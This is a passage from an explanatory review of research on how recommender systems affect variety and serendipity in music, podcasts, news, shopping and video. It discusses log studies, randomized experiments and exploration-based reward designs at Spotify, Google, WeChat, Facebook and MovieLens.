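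| Group | Narrow listeners | Varied listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers: left within a year | 30 above | 5 above |
| Highly active subscribers: left within a year | 3 above | 7 below |
| Most active free users: started paying | 3 above | 38 above |

These gaps are large. If variety causes loyalty, even a company that wanted only subscription revenue would have a reason to protect variety, though a week-long test would miss the benefit. The models in which an engagement-maximizing service neglects unfamiliar songs would then describe a company that earns less than it could.

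But the researchers suggest a simpler possibility, that people who love music tend both to listen widely and to stay subscribed. Shared accounts could also help explain the link. A family of four on one subscription would look like one person with very broad tastes, and could be less likely to cancel because its members would have to agree.

The variety in a subscriber's listening is also fairly stable. Subscribers' scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores a year later. The researchers conclude that variety is mostly a trait of the listener. If so, pushing narrow listeners towards variety might not make them loyal customers. However, scores could also be stable because the recommender makes similar suggestions every month, which gives people less reason to change.

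### Variety without surprise

Even a perfect measure of variety would not measure serendipity. Suppose Ines spends a month alternating between a folk playlist and a disco playlist, and knows both by heart. Her listening is varied, but she discovers nothing. The next month she plays only folk, most of it by singers she has never heard of, and comes to love three of them. Her variety score falls, even though she has discovered more music she loves.

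Spotify played a Belarusian band to the new wave fan whom Binst and colleagues interviewed. The discovery mattered a great deal to him, but it would have raised his variety score only slightly because he already liked the genre.

The Spotify users whose listening became more varied did this partly by playing songs from their own collections, which they must already have come across. Programmed listening could easily be narrower than organic listening yet still contain more songs that are new to the listener. Anderson and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish a first play from a hundredth, so it can't be used to check whether this happened.

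### From buying songs to streaming them

Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) counted first plays in *Changing Their Tune*. They used a service that records what its members play on more than 100 devices and programs, including iTunes and Spotify, so they could see listening before and after people switched. They identified 507 people who took up Spotify during 2014 and 2015 and 1,471 who never did.

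Their method, called difference in differences, compares changes instead of levels. In an invented example, people who take up Spotify go from listening to 100 artists a year to 160, while similar non-users go from 100 to 110. Something other than Spotify presumably accounts for the non-users' ten extra artists, so the estimated effect of Spotify is 60 − 10 = 50 artists a year.

Researchers estimated that, between six months and a year after adopting Spotify, people were listening to 49 percent more music than they otherwise would have. They played more artists, songs and genres, which could result simply from playing more music, but their listening was also less concentrated on a few favourites. The increase in variety was largest at first and shrank over the following months without disappearing. People who had listened narrowly before the switch typically gained the most.

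New music also made up more of adopters' listening. On average, they returned to a new song less often than before, but they played their best discoveries more. A listener who buys ten songs a year may play even the dull ones a few times because she has paid for them. If she can try a hundred for free, she will play most of them only once, but the best of the hundred will probably be better than the best of the ten. A service that judged new music by average repeat plays would wrongly conclude that discovery had got worse.

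The researchers used a broad definition of a new song, though, counting any song that had not appeared earlier in a person's recorded history, which went back to January 2013. That would include Ines's disco hit from her school days and a song she had heard every day in a café. Repeat plays are better evidence that she valued a song, but not that she found it by chance.

People also choose when to subscribe. Someone may sign up because she has just become more interested in music, and would have explored more that year even without subscribing. The researchers matched adopters to non-adopters with similar histories, and difference in differences removes any lasting gap between the two groups, but neither method rules out a recent change in interest.

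A bigger limitation for judging recommenders is that streaming changed the price of listening to a variety of music as well as the software. Stanford GSB's *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes* explains that subscribers pay nothing extra to try another artist, and that the researchers wanted to know the effect of this change in cost. They didn't compare people with and without a recommender. Everyone in the sample, including those who never took up Spotify, had joined the tracking service, which exists to recommend music. The result shows that a large catalogue at no extra cost helps people find music. Spotify's recommendations may have added to that effect or reduced it.

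People who miss the old days often compare streaming with radio, and the result again depends on how variety is measured. *Follow the guides* (2021) compares streaming histories with the programmes of popular French stations over the same period. Radio was usually more repetitive than people's own listening, but it often played more songs by less popular artists. The comparison somewhat overstates the variety that radio listeners hear, since a station broadcasts all day and nobody hears all of it.

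Within streaming, the same researchers found that algorithms and human editors could have opposite effects on variety, and that the direction of the effect depended strongly on the type of listener. Any average for "recommendations" is therefore hard to interpret, because a service could narrow some people's listening and broaden others' while its overall figure stayed the same.

### News from outlets people didn't choose

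For news, researchers usually measure variety by counting outlets or checking their political balance. *Automated Serendipity* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2018) compared people who use search engines to find news with people who don't. It used survey answers, not logs. The answers came from the British, German, Spanish and US samples of the 2017 Digital News Report, a survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

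In all four countries, people who searched for news used more outlets on average. They were also more likely to use both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and used the two kinds in more equal numbers. Fletcher and Nielsen conclude that search leads people to sources they would not otherwise have used, which they call "automated serendipity".

The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets* gives a possible reason for the greater variety. Someone who types in the Guardian's address will get the Guardian, but someone who looks for a story through a search engine, social network or news aggregator often clicks on one of the top results, whichever outlet it comes from. News reading on these platforms is spread much more evenly across outlets. The BBC accounts for only about 15 to 20 percent of the articles people read there, and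 other outlets sometimes match or overtake it.

The mechanism is believable, but news enthusiasts probably both search more and read more outlets. Fletcher and Nielsen adjusted for other differences between the groups, but this accounts for interest in news only as far as the survey measured it. Readers who arrive from a search results page may also forget whose article they read, so the true difference could be larger than the survey shows.

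"Serendipity" is a strong word for this, because the reader was looking for the story and only the outlet was accidental. If the fifth outlet's report of a press conference repeats the other four, it raises her count of outlets by one but gives her little new information. An article that gives her a new view of the subject is a better candidate for serendipity, but it also raises the count by only one.

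Search could also broaden each person's reading while sending everyone to the same places. *Google News and Machine Gatekeepers* describes a test in which 78 people in Britain searched Google News for four terms and reported the first five articles for each. The results were very similar from one person to the next, with little sign of personalization. This is better evidence than Pariser's example of two friends searching for "BP", and it suggests that readers are not each shown entirely different news. It also suggests that automated serendipity leads people to much the same unexpected articles.

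### Filter bubbles on newer feeds

Search results and social feeds may work differently, and the evidence on feeds has become less reassuring. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on political separation, much of which uses the isolation index. The index is the share of the average conservative's news exposure that comes from conservative outlets, minus the same share for the average liberal. If conservative outlets make up 60 percent of what the average conservative sees and 40 percent of what the average liberal sees, the index is 0.2.

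Earlier studies put the index at about 0.08 for online news and between 0.17 and 0.25 for Facebook. Facebook's figure is higher than that of most offline media but well below that of people's face-to-face contacts, which are more separated by this measure. But most of these estimates predate platforms' move to fully algorithmic ranking. Capozza and colleagues report high separation in more recent platform data, including a part of the news system with an almost exclusively conservative audience.

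The index compares groups, so it is a poor measure of how varied any one person's reading is. A conservative who reads one conservative newspaper has the same effect on the index as a conservative who reads thirty.

Low variety in usage records doesn't show whether the algorithm caused it. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found in 2015 that Facebook users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing outlets more than the feed's ranking did. Bakshy worked at Facebook, which had an obvious interest in that finding, though Eli Pariser, the author of *The Filter Bubble*, called the work good science.

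Users may not want the narrower selection they get, even if their own choices cause most of the narrowing. Capozza and colleagues describe research by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), who found that the Facebook pages people follow are more ideologically extreme and less reliable than the selection those same people say they want. This is partly because changing a list of sources is a nuisance, so people leave old choices in place. Some of the narrowness in usage records may therefore result from neither the algorithm nor users' preferences.

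Ranking can also distort what people see. Epstein and colleagues (2026), also in the review, examined the feeds of 715 American users of X. Posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow reflected their stated values, but the ranking tended to amplify values that conflicted with those. This finding concerns values rather than variety, but it shows that choosing sources well doesn't guarantee a feed that suits the reader.

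According to the review, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) found that YouTube's algorithm promotes an increasingly narrow range of ideological content, which produces mild echo chambers. They found no evidence that it drives people towards ever more extreme videos. The narrowing is the closest finding to the filter bubble Pariser described, though the effect is much weaker than a separate universe.

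Brown and colleagues measured variety on a political scale, but most of what people see online isn't political. Smartphone data from the 2024 American election, which the review also covers, show that the median participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day. Participants saw almost ten times as many sports and entertainment celebrities as politicians. The range of political views a person sees may therefore not reflect how often they come across new subjects, such as pottery, chess openings or desert blues.

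## Experiments that switch personalization on or off

An experiment can show whether recommendations narrow people's listening or whether people who want more of the same use recommendations more, which the log studies of Spotify couldn't do. The service randomly assigns users to different versions, so each group has about the same mix of curious and settled listeners. If the groups are large and one then behaves differently, the version it got is almost certainly the cause.

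Researchers have to choose what the group without personalization gets. They have compared personalized selection with lists of popular items, no recommendations, articles that friends shared, and posts in chronological order. Some of the disagreement between their results probably comes from this choice.

### Podcasts on Spotify

The experiment that comes closest to testing the criticism of optimization ran on Spotify from 18 April to 2 May 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All of them saw ten podcasts on a shelf called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For the control group, Spotify picked the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural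 network picked podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The only aim in both cases was to get people to play more podcasts.

The researchers measured individual diversity by Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly a person's plays are spread over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₁₃ ln s₁₃)

Each s is the share of the person's plays in one category, and categories with no plays add nothing. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits plays equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. For aggregate diversity, the researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the group's average.

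| Measure | Change with personalized recommendations |
|---|---|
| People who played at least one podcast | +36% |
| Podcast plays per person | +29% |
| Individual diversity, among people who played a podcast | −12% |
| Individual diversity, among all users | +21% |
| Aggregate diversity | +6% |

Personalization therefore made listeners' choices narrower and less like one another's, which is roughly what Pariser feared. But the effect on average individual diversity becomes positive when we include people who played nothing. They have an entropy of 0, the same as a person who plays only comedy. The personalized shelf turned some of them into listeners, which raised the average.

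Leaving out the people who played nothing creates a different problem, because the personalized shelf attracted people who would have ignored the popular podcasts. The listeners in the two groups are therefore no longer comparable. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found an 11 percent fall in their individual diversity. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between the groups, and three variables may not be enough. By the same method, these people played slightly fewer podcasts than they would have without personalization, so the whole increase in plays came from people who would otherwise have played nothing.

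The narrowing is also hard to interpret because listeners played so little, with the control group averaging about 1.6 plays each over the two weeks. Many podcasts have several category tags, and the researchers divided each play equally among them. One play of *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, scores 1.39 for diversity, twice the score for one play each of a pure comedy podcast and a pure news podcast. If the popular podcasts had more tags, that alone would make the control group look more varied. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difference this explains, though they argue a podcast with fewer tags probably does cover fewer topics.

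The effects extended beyond the home screen. Plays that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search, rose by 10 percent, and the individual diversity of those plays was 3 percent lower. The researchers suggest that recommendations may change what people look for on their own. A more ordinary explanation is that people who find a show on the shelf return to it through search or their library.

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until 17 July. The effects shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. They conclude that a service can "course correct" if its recommendations have a bad influence on what people play. However, Spotify gave everybody the personalized shelf in late May, so the two groups would have become more alike after that anyway. The weeks between the test and that change are better evidence, but only that two weeks with one shelf had little lasting effect. The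 shelf also vanished as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so the people it influenced had seen the least of it.

Personalization looks better if we ask about discovery instead of variety. About 65 in every 1,000 people shown the personalized shelf tried a podcast, compared with 48 in every 1,000 shown the popular one. For the extra 17, it was their first podcast on Spotify, and for some it may have been their first anywhere. If one of them came to love a history podcast, she would have gained more than she lost by not sampling a second category. But the researchers didn't ask whether people liked what they played, and they explicitly leave open whether personalization made users better or worse off.

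### An online shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found almost the opposite pattern. They used data from an experiment that one of North America's five largest retailers ran on its Canadian website from 8 to 22 August 2013, with 1,138,238 users. About a tenth of the users saw a panel of products on each product page under the heading "People who viewed this item also viewed". Another tenth saw a panel based on purchases instead of views. The rest saw no recommendations.

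Lee and Hosanagar measured aggregate diversity by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally well and approaches 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. Both recommendation panels raised the coefficient, so sales became more concentrated. In home and pet goods, for example, it was 0.68 without recommendations and 0.80 with the panel based on purchases.

The variety of each person's own purchases didn't fall consistently, and for films it rose. The panel based on purchases also led people to buy across more departments. Without recommendations, the best-selling subcategory shared at least one buyer with 43 others, and with the panel it shared buyers with 61. Lee and Hosanagar explain that the recommendations led people to explore, but led similar people to the same products. Collaborative filtering can't recommend a product that hardly anyone has viewed or bought,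 so people who explore tend to end up with things that are already popular.

The evidence on individuals is much weaker than the evidence on the whole shop. Only about 1.5 percent of users bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, which leaves no variety to measure.

The recommendation panels increased sales of both niche and popular products, but popular products gained more, so niche products lost market share. For shoppers, the rise in niche sales matters more than the loss of share, because a find doesn't become less valuable when other people buy more bestsellers.

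### How one person's range and everybody's can move apart

An example with three users shows how both experiments could be right. Suppose Ines, the folk listener from earlier, and her friends Omar and Petra buy records from a shop and play podcasts on an app.

| | Ines | Omar | Petra | Kinds per person | Kinds across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, no recommendations | Folk | Jazz | Metal | 1 | 3 |
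| Shop, "also bought" panel | Folk, jazz | Folk, jazz | Folk, jazz | 2 | 2 |
| App, popular podcasts | Comedy, news | Comedy, news | Comedy, news | 2 | 2 |
| App, personalized podcasts | History | Comedy | Sport | 1 | 3 |

The shop's panel doubles each person's range, but metal disappears from the market. Someone who worries about Ines would therefore prefer to have the panel, but someone who worries about metal bands would not. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) had already shown in theory that a recommender can lead each person to new products while pushing everybody towards the same ones. In the app, personalization halves each person's range, but history and sport appear.

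Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The difference in measures can't explain the disagreement about aggregate diversity, though, because Holtz and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which Lee and Hosanagar used. For the 1,000 most-played podcasts, it was 0.692 with the popular shelf and 0.642 with the personalized one, which means that personalization spread plays more evenly.

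The difference between the control groups is a more likely explanation. Spotify's control users saw the same ten hits as everyone else of their age, gender and country, and almost any personalized list would spread plays more widely than that. The shop's control users had no panel and found products for themselves. If this is right, recommendations concentrate demand more than unaided browsing does but less than a bestseller list does. An experiment that made both comparisons on one service with the same users would settle the question, but no one has run one.

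Estimates for Netflix fit this explanation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of viewers' choices, which the researchers checked against an experiment that changed how prominently Netflix recommended different categories. According to the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity ranking would reduce viewing by 12 percent and make it less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16 percent and barely increase diversity. The paper also finds the largest gains for titles of middling popularity. It would be reasonable to look for valued discoveries among these titles, since a viewer is less likely to have already heard of them than of a hit.

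Personalization may affect news differently. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) that compared an algorithm with human editors at an online news site. Personalization reduced the variety of each reader's choices, even in parts of the site that were not personalized. An editor's front page shows everyone sport, politics and science, so its variety is harder for an algorithm to match than that of a bestseller list.

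### An algorithm against friends

Friends are another traditional source of chance discoveries. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, compared friends' recommendations with an algorithm's on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform, from 14 to 27 January 2022. They randomly divided 2,141,267 users of its article channel, Top Stories, into three groups of about 714,000. One group got articles an algorithm selected to increase clicks, likes and return visits. The other two got articles their WeChat contacts had endorsed, one with the contacts' names and the other without.

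Each article had one of 60 topic tags, such as education or religion. An article counted as novel if the user hadn't clicked on anything with the same tag in the previous month. The share of novel articles on people's screens was about 1.3 percentage points lower with the algorithm than with friends' articles. But among the articles people clicked on, the novel share was 2.8 points higher with the algorithm than with friends' articles shown without the friends' names. Adding the names to friends' articles raised the novel share of clicked articles by only 0.7 points.

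This can happen if the algorithm is better than friends at picking articles on new topics that will appeal to a user. In an invented example, a user's friends show her 320 articles on new topics and 680 on familiar ones. She clicks on 5 percent of the new articles and 10 percent of the familiar ones, or 16 and 68 articles, so 19 percent of her clicks are on new topics. The algorithm shows her 300 new and 700 familiar articles. She clicks on 7 percent of the new ones and 10 percent of the familiar ones, or 21 and 70 articles, so the share rises to 23 percent.

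The real users did prefer familiar topics. Their odds of clicking on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them, after adjusting for factors such as the article's popularity and place in the list. The algorithm weakened this preference somewhat, and friends' names weakened it less.

Researchers would therefore have called the algorithm narrowing if they counted only what a feed shows, and broadening if they counted only clicks. Clicks are closer to what a person discovers, because an article she scrolls past can't change her interests, but clicking on an article doesn't prove that she valued it.

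"Novel" is a broad label here too. Users had clicked on an average of 12.5 articles in the previous month, so on average at least 47 of the 60 topics counted as new to them. Chess would count as novel even for someone with an old interest in it who hadn't clicked on a chess article for five weeks. The comparison with friends was also imperfect, because when friends' articles ran out, WeChat filled the gap with the algorithm's choices, which made the groups more alike. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of the algorithm's effect as minimums.

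Still, the experiment suggests that an algorithm built for engagement need not reduce people's contact with new subjects, at least when the alternative is what their friends share.

### Feeds in order of time

A chronological feed comes closest to switching the ranking off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first during the 2020 American election. The control group kept the usual ranking. The researchers measured political attitudes for up to three months after the experiment began.

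The chronological feed had mixed effects. According to Guess and colleagues, it showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta, which owns both platforms, ranks sources lower if they repeatedly share misinformation, and a chronological feed removes this penalty. The article also reports that switching to the chronological feed cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half.

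People spent much less time on the platforms when their feed was chronological. Critics of ranking might see this as an escape from compulsive scrolling, and defenders as evidence that the feed had become less interesting. Kleinberg and colleagues show with their model that time spent is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Less time also means fewer chances to come across something good, even if each post is more surprising.

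Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people who got the chronological feed on Facebook used Instagram more. Their total exposure to new things could therefore have changed less than their exposure on Facebook, or in a different direction.

The published categories, like the political measures of variety in the log studies, don't show how often people came across new subjects. A chronological feed can also be dull, because it contains only posts written or shared by sources the user is connected to.

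*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that kept Facebook's algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the same election. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change on eight measures. So a service can widen what people see without rebuilding its whole feed. Users may still have valued the wider selection, because someone can enjoy an unexpected article without changing her mind about a candidate.

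### The wish to talk about it

Personalization may also affect people's conversations, which a streaming service doesn't log. *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement* (Lee and Johar, 2025) describes eleven experiments on music and short videos. They tested whether personalized content, compared with other content or none, makes people want to discuss the subject in general, such as music rather than just the songs they had heard.

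The effect depended on how strongly people identified with the subject. Casual followers became more willing to talk about it, and devoted ones became less willing.

Lee and Johar attribute this to two effects of personalized content. It makes the subject more enjoyable, which matters most to casual followers, who want a pleasant topic of conversation. It also makes people less confident in their knowledge, which matters most to devoted fans, who want to seem knowledgeable. A fan who finds her own music has to listen to many songs she dislikes, and they teach her what she likes and why. If Spotify searches its 100 million tracks for her, she may enjoy the results but feel that she no longer knows the music well.

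The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show that anyone had fewer conversations. Lee and Johar also limit their claim to catalogues too large to search unaided, and don't expect the same loss of confidence with smaller sets, such as the books in a series. In their account, people perceive content as personalized only when it matches their tastes and comes with a message that it was chosen for them. A service could therefore try dropping the "made for you" label to protect fans' confidence, though casual listeners might lose some of the extra enjoyment.

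If intentions do carry over into behaviour, a service that made its keenest listeners talk less could reduce other people's chance discoveries too, without any change in its own logs. People like Ines hear of desert blues partly through friends who talk about it constantly. On WeChat, friends' articles were more novel than the algorithm's, although people clicked on fewer of the novel ones. On the other hand, casual listeners would be talking more, and there are probably more of them. Researchers would have to follow real conversations to find out which effect is larger.

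### Longer tests and better questions

These experiments use random assignment, so they provide good evidence of cause, but most last only a few weeks and cover a single service. In Knight's model, a test that short misses the benefits of exploration. It could also miss a harm that builds up slowly.

Companies already have some of what a longer test would need. Spotify keeps certain users out of experiments on its home screen for long periods, though Holtz and colleagues excluded these users from their analysis. Netflix withheld its 2025 improvements to personalization from a control group, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. If companies kept such groups for years, they could check whether tastes drift apart. But Netflix's control group still gets personalized recommendations from the older system, so it can't show what viewers would find without personalization.

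An experiment on some of a service's users also leaves the supply of things to find almost unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Guess and colleagues' design can't capture how ranking changes what people post. The same applies to podcasts. If personalization lets a show about medieval cookery find an audience, more people may start making shows like it, but not within a fortnight. A two-week test would also miss any niche producers who give up because of the "also bought" panel.

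The easiest problem for the researchers to fix is the lack of any measure of valued surprises. Variety scores can't replace such a measure, because someone with narrow habits may still make more discoveries than someone with varied habits. The researchers could send a short questionnaire, such as Binst and Smets's, to a random sample of each group at the end of the test and again a year later. The answers would show which group had made more discoveries it valued.

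## Experiments that add exploration to a live service

A company worried about lost discoveries can keep its personalized recommender but change the objective to reward showing people things outside their known tastes. This is a form of exploration, and Google, Spotify and Taobao have all published live tests of it since 2021. These tests compare a service with and without exploration, so they provide direct evidence on whether a company can build serendipity into a recommender without losing money or users.

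A music service can explore a listener's tastes, for example by playing Ines a desert blues song to find out whether she likes the style. It can also explore its catalogue, for example by playing an unknown band's first single to a thousand people to find out who likes it. Either can lead to a happy discovery, but the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people, so researchers have to test them differently.

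### Three ways to reward a discovery

At Google, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested ways of exploring users' tastes on a platform with billions of users. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed Taobao shoppers.) They started with a recommender that reads a user's history and gives each of 10 million items a probability. Training raises the probability of items that earn a high reward:

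R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the user's response to the recommended item, r₁ is the response to whatever comes next, and so on. The discount γ makes later responses count for less. If the user ignores the recommended item, R is zero.

The first method adds a bonus for entropy, here applied to how evenly the system spreads its probability over items:

objective = expected reward + α × entropy

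The larger α is, the closer the system gets to picking at random. The bonus is the same whether or not the user likes the extra items.

The second method multiplies the reward for a discovery by a constant c, which was 4 in the live test:

reward = c × R, if the item reveals a new interest

reward = R, otherwise

An item reveals a new interest if the user responds well to it and it belongs to a different topic from everything else she responded to in the past week. The topics are 10,000 groups of items that people tend to consume one after another.

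Researchers studying exploration in other fields usually add a novelty bonus instead of multiplying. An example with invented rewards for Ines shows why multiplying works better here.

| Song | Reward | New topic? | With 5 added for novelty | Multiplied by 4 for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk song she plays to the end | 4 | No | 4 | 4 |
| Desert blues song she loves | 5 | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| Pop song she half listens to | 1 | Yes | 6 | 4 |
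| Death metal track she skips | 0 | Yes | 5 | 0 |

If the engineers add a bonus to a song's score, even the skipped death metal track scores higher than the folk song. If they multiply the score by the bonus instead, a song she skips still scores zero, and the song she loves gains far more than the one she tolerates.

Even with a multiplier, the system is rewarded for responses rather than finds. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 4 would raise the unfamiliar songs' score from 0.12 to 0.48, above the familiar songs' 0.30, so the system would switch to them. The switch would be good for the listener if a find is worth 5 clicks, but bad if it is worth only 3. The rule limits the harm because a topic stops earning the extra reward once she has responded to it.

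The third method gives discoveries relatively more influence on later recommendations. The model keeps a running summary of each user and updates it after every item. If Ines enjoys one desert blues song among fifty folk songs, the summary may hardly change. Chen and colleagues therefore flagged every past item that was both surprising and well received. With the flags, the model's updates were about 11 percent smaller after ordinary items and slightly larger after discoveries.

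### What the rewards changed

The researchers first tested these methods on stored records. In the table, accuracy is how well the top 50 recommendations matched what users later consumed. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that users responded well to and that came from a topic missing from their past year of activity.

| System | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
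| Original recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Weak entropy bonus (α = 0.1) | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Stronger entropy bonus (α = 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Multiplied reward | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Multiplied reward and flag | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

All four changes made the recommendations more diverse and less accurate. The multiplied reward and the flag together raised serendipity by about a quarter. The stronger entropy bonus lowered serendipity because so many of the extra items were irrelevant.

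In live tests, neither entropy bonus significantly improved Google's main measure of users' enjoyment, which the paper doesn't define, and the stronger bonus slightly lowered it. The multiplied reward improved the measure in a six-week test, and the gain grew during the test. Users also engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened. Adding the flag brought a further improvement in a two-week test against the multiplied reward alone.

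Chen and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that serendipity was responsible. The system with the stronger entropy bonus matched the multiplied-reward system on diversity, and the one with the weaker bonus matched it on accuracy, but users enjoyed neither more than the original. Only the serendipity score was higher for the systems that users did enjoy more. The inference is sensible, but it rests on very few systems, and changing the reward alters recommendations in more ways than these scores can capture.

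Another of their tests gives a reason to be cautious about serendipity scores. They tried defining surprise by who made an item instead of by its topic. This raised the corresponding serendipity score offline from 0.078 to 0.087, about as much as one would hope, but made no difference to enjoyment in the live service.

They also found that significantly more casual users, who were active on one to four days in a fortnight, became regular "core" users with the flag than without it. This is better evidence than the Spotify records in which varied listeners tended to stay, because Google compared randomized groups. But the test lasted only two weeks, and its control group already had the multiplied reward. It therefore measured only the effect of adding the flag, which had raised the offline serendipity score from 0.044 to just 0.046. Users may also have visited more often because the service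 had become more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, rather than more valuable.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the benefit

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary tests of exploring the catalogue tend to show neutral or negative effects on engagement, partly because they divide users into groups that all share the same catalogue.

Suppose a video service gives half its users a few slots of untested videos. Most of the videos are poor, so these users watch a little less. One is an excellent cooking video, and once these users have responded well to it, the recommender starts offering it to everyone, including the control group. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, but only the first group was shown the poor videos, so the test can show a loss even if exploration is good for users overall.

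Another problem with a small test is that hardly any new videos will be seen enough to become popular. If 5 percent of users explore the entire catalogue, each new video gets only a small fraction of the trial views it would get after a full launch.

Su and colleagues therefore split the catalogue too. For example, 5 percent of users might see only their own 5 percent of the videos, while a control group of the same size sees a different 5 percent. Videos by the same creator usually stay in the same group. The researchers then measure the "discoverable corpus", the number of videos that get more than a set number of positive responses within a set period. A video loses its exploration slots after a certain number of positive responses, and only later responses count, so it can't be counted just because the service kept promoting it.

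Researchers reserved slots on one of the largest short-video platforms for videos that were new or had few responses. The number of videos that passed 100 positive responses within a week rose by 119 percent, and the number that passed 1,000 rose by 58.5 percent. Over three months, the numbers that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million each rose by about half. The exploration group's lead grew over time because its creators went on to make more successful videos.

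The researchers ran a separate four-week experiment to test whether viewers benefit from a larger pool. They hid a different random part of the catalogue from each user in the treatment group. They counted users as satisfied if a model predicted they would give a good answer to a satisfaction survey. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when more of the catalogue was hidden. The loss also grew over the four weeks. From this they infer that enlarging the pool would make users more satisfied.

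Exploration might benefit viewers, but removing videos at random takes away established favourites as well as obscure ones, while exploration mostly adds new videos. Viewers have limited time, so losing videos can also matter more to them than gaining the same number. Su and colleagues warn that the benefit may level off. The evidence that exploration helps more videos find an audience is much stronger than the evidence that each viewer gains from it.

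They also tested a method that explores where its predictions are uncertain. For each video, it estimates the chance that the user will watch to the end and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random score for each video from the range of plausible values and ranks the videos by these scores. If the estimate is 70 percent for a familiar video, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 60 percent for a new one, with a standard deviation of 15, the new video will get the higher score about one time in four. As responses come in, the uncertainty shrinks, and the new video keeps appearing only if enough users watch it to the end.

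In a six-week test that split only the users, this method increased the number of satisfied daily users and raised the number of topics people responded well to by 1.25 percent. When the researchers also split the catalogue, the discoverable corpus grew by 5 to 6 percent. Ordinary tests can therefore show the benefits of exploration, particularly if the system explores sparingly. The researchers also suspect that people who watch short videos like fresh ones.

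### A field experiment on a film site

MovieLens is a useful comparison because university researchers run it as a non-commercial site. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, first interviewed 17 of its active users. Twelve of the 16 who answered the question had at some point felt pigeonholed by recommendations. But six of the ten who gave an opinion on this were neutral, saying that both narrow and broad recommendations could be useful, depending on the situation.

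The researchers then ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 active users in November and December 2022. They sorted all the films into 24 groups by content and split users at the median by how varied their past ratings were. A third of each half got a new row of "broad recommendations" at the top of the home page, drawn from all 24 groups. Another third got the row plus a slider to set how broad it should be. The rest, the control group, kept the old page. Everyone saw a message saying that their recommendations might change, so that the announcement itself wouldn't cause a difference between the groups.

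| | Old page | Broad row | Broad row and slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users with narrow tastes** | | | |
| Logins per month, during the test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Logins per month, in the next three months | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| **Users with varied tastes** | | | |
| Films rated, during the test | 9.2 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Wish list additions per visit, during the test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Wish list additions per visit, in the next three months | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

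People with narrow tastes came back more often, even after the new features were removed. People with varied tastes rated more films when they had the broad row, but they added fewer to their wish lists afterwards. A company that measured only activity would have counted the row as a success with both groups. The wish lists suggest that people with varied tastes were finding fewer films they wanted to see, perhaps because their recommendations were already broad enough.

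Not all these differences are reliable, because Sun and colleagues compared three versions of the page on seven measures, in two groups and two periods, and that many comparisons would produce a few differences by chance. The extra logins with the slider are the least likely to be due to chance. They found no significant change in the variety of films people rated, so the narrow group visited more without clearly watching a wider range of films.

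In a follow-up survey, people with the plain row were more satisfied than people with the slider. One person in the plain-row group complained that MovieLens predicted ratings below three stars for the films it was recommending most, and said, "I'd rather skip those." A commercial service that doesn't display its predictions would avoid that complaint, but it would still be recommending films with low predicted ratings.

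### Language models that propose new interests

An ordinary recommender that has never shown desert blues to folk listeners has no record of them enjoying it. A language model is trained on text from outside the service, so it can suggest connections that the service's records don't contain. Researchers at Google have been developing this idea since 2024.

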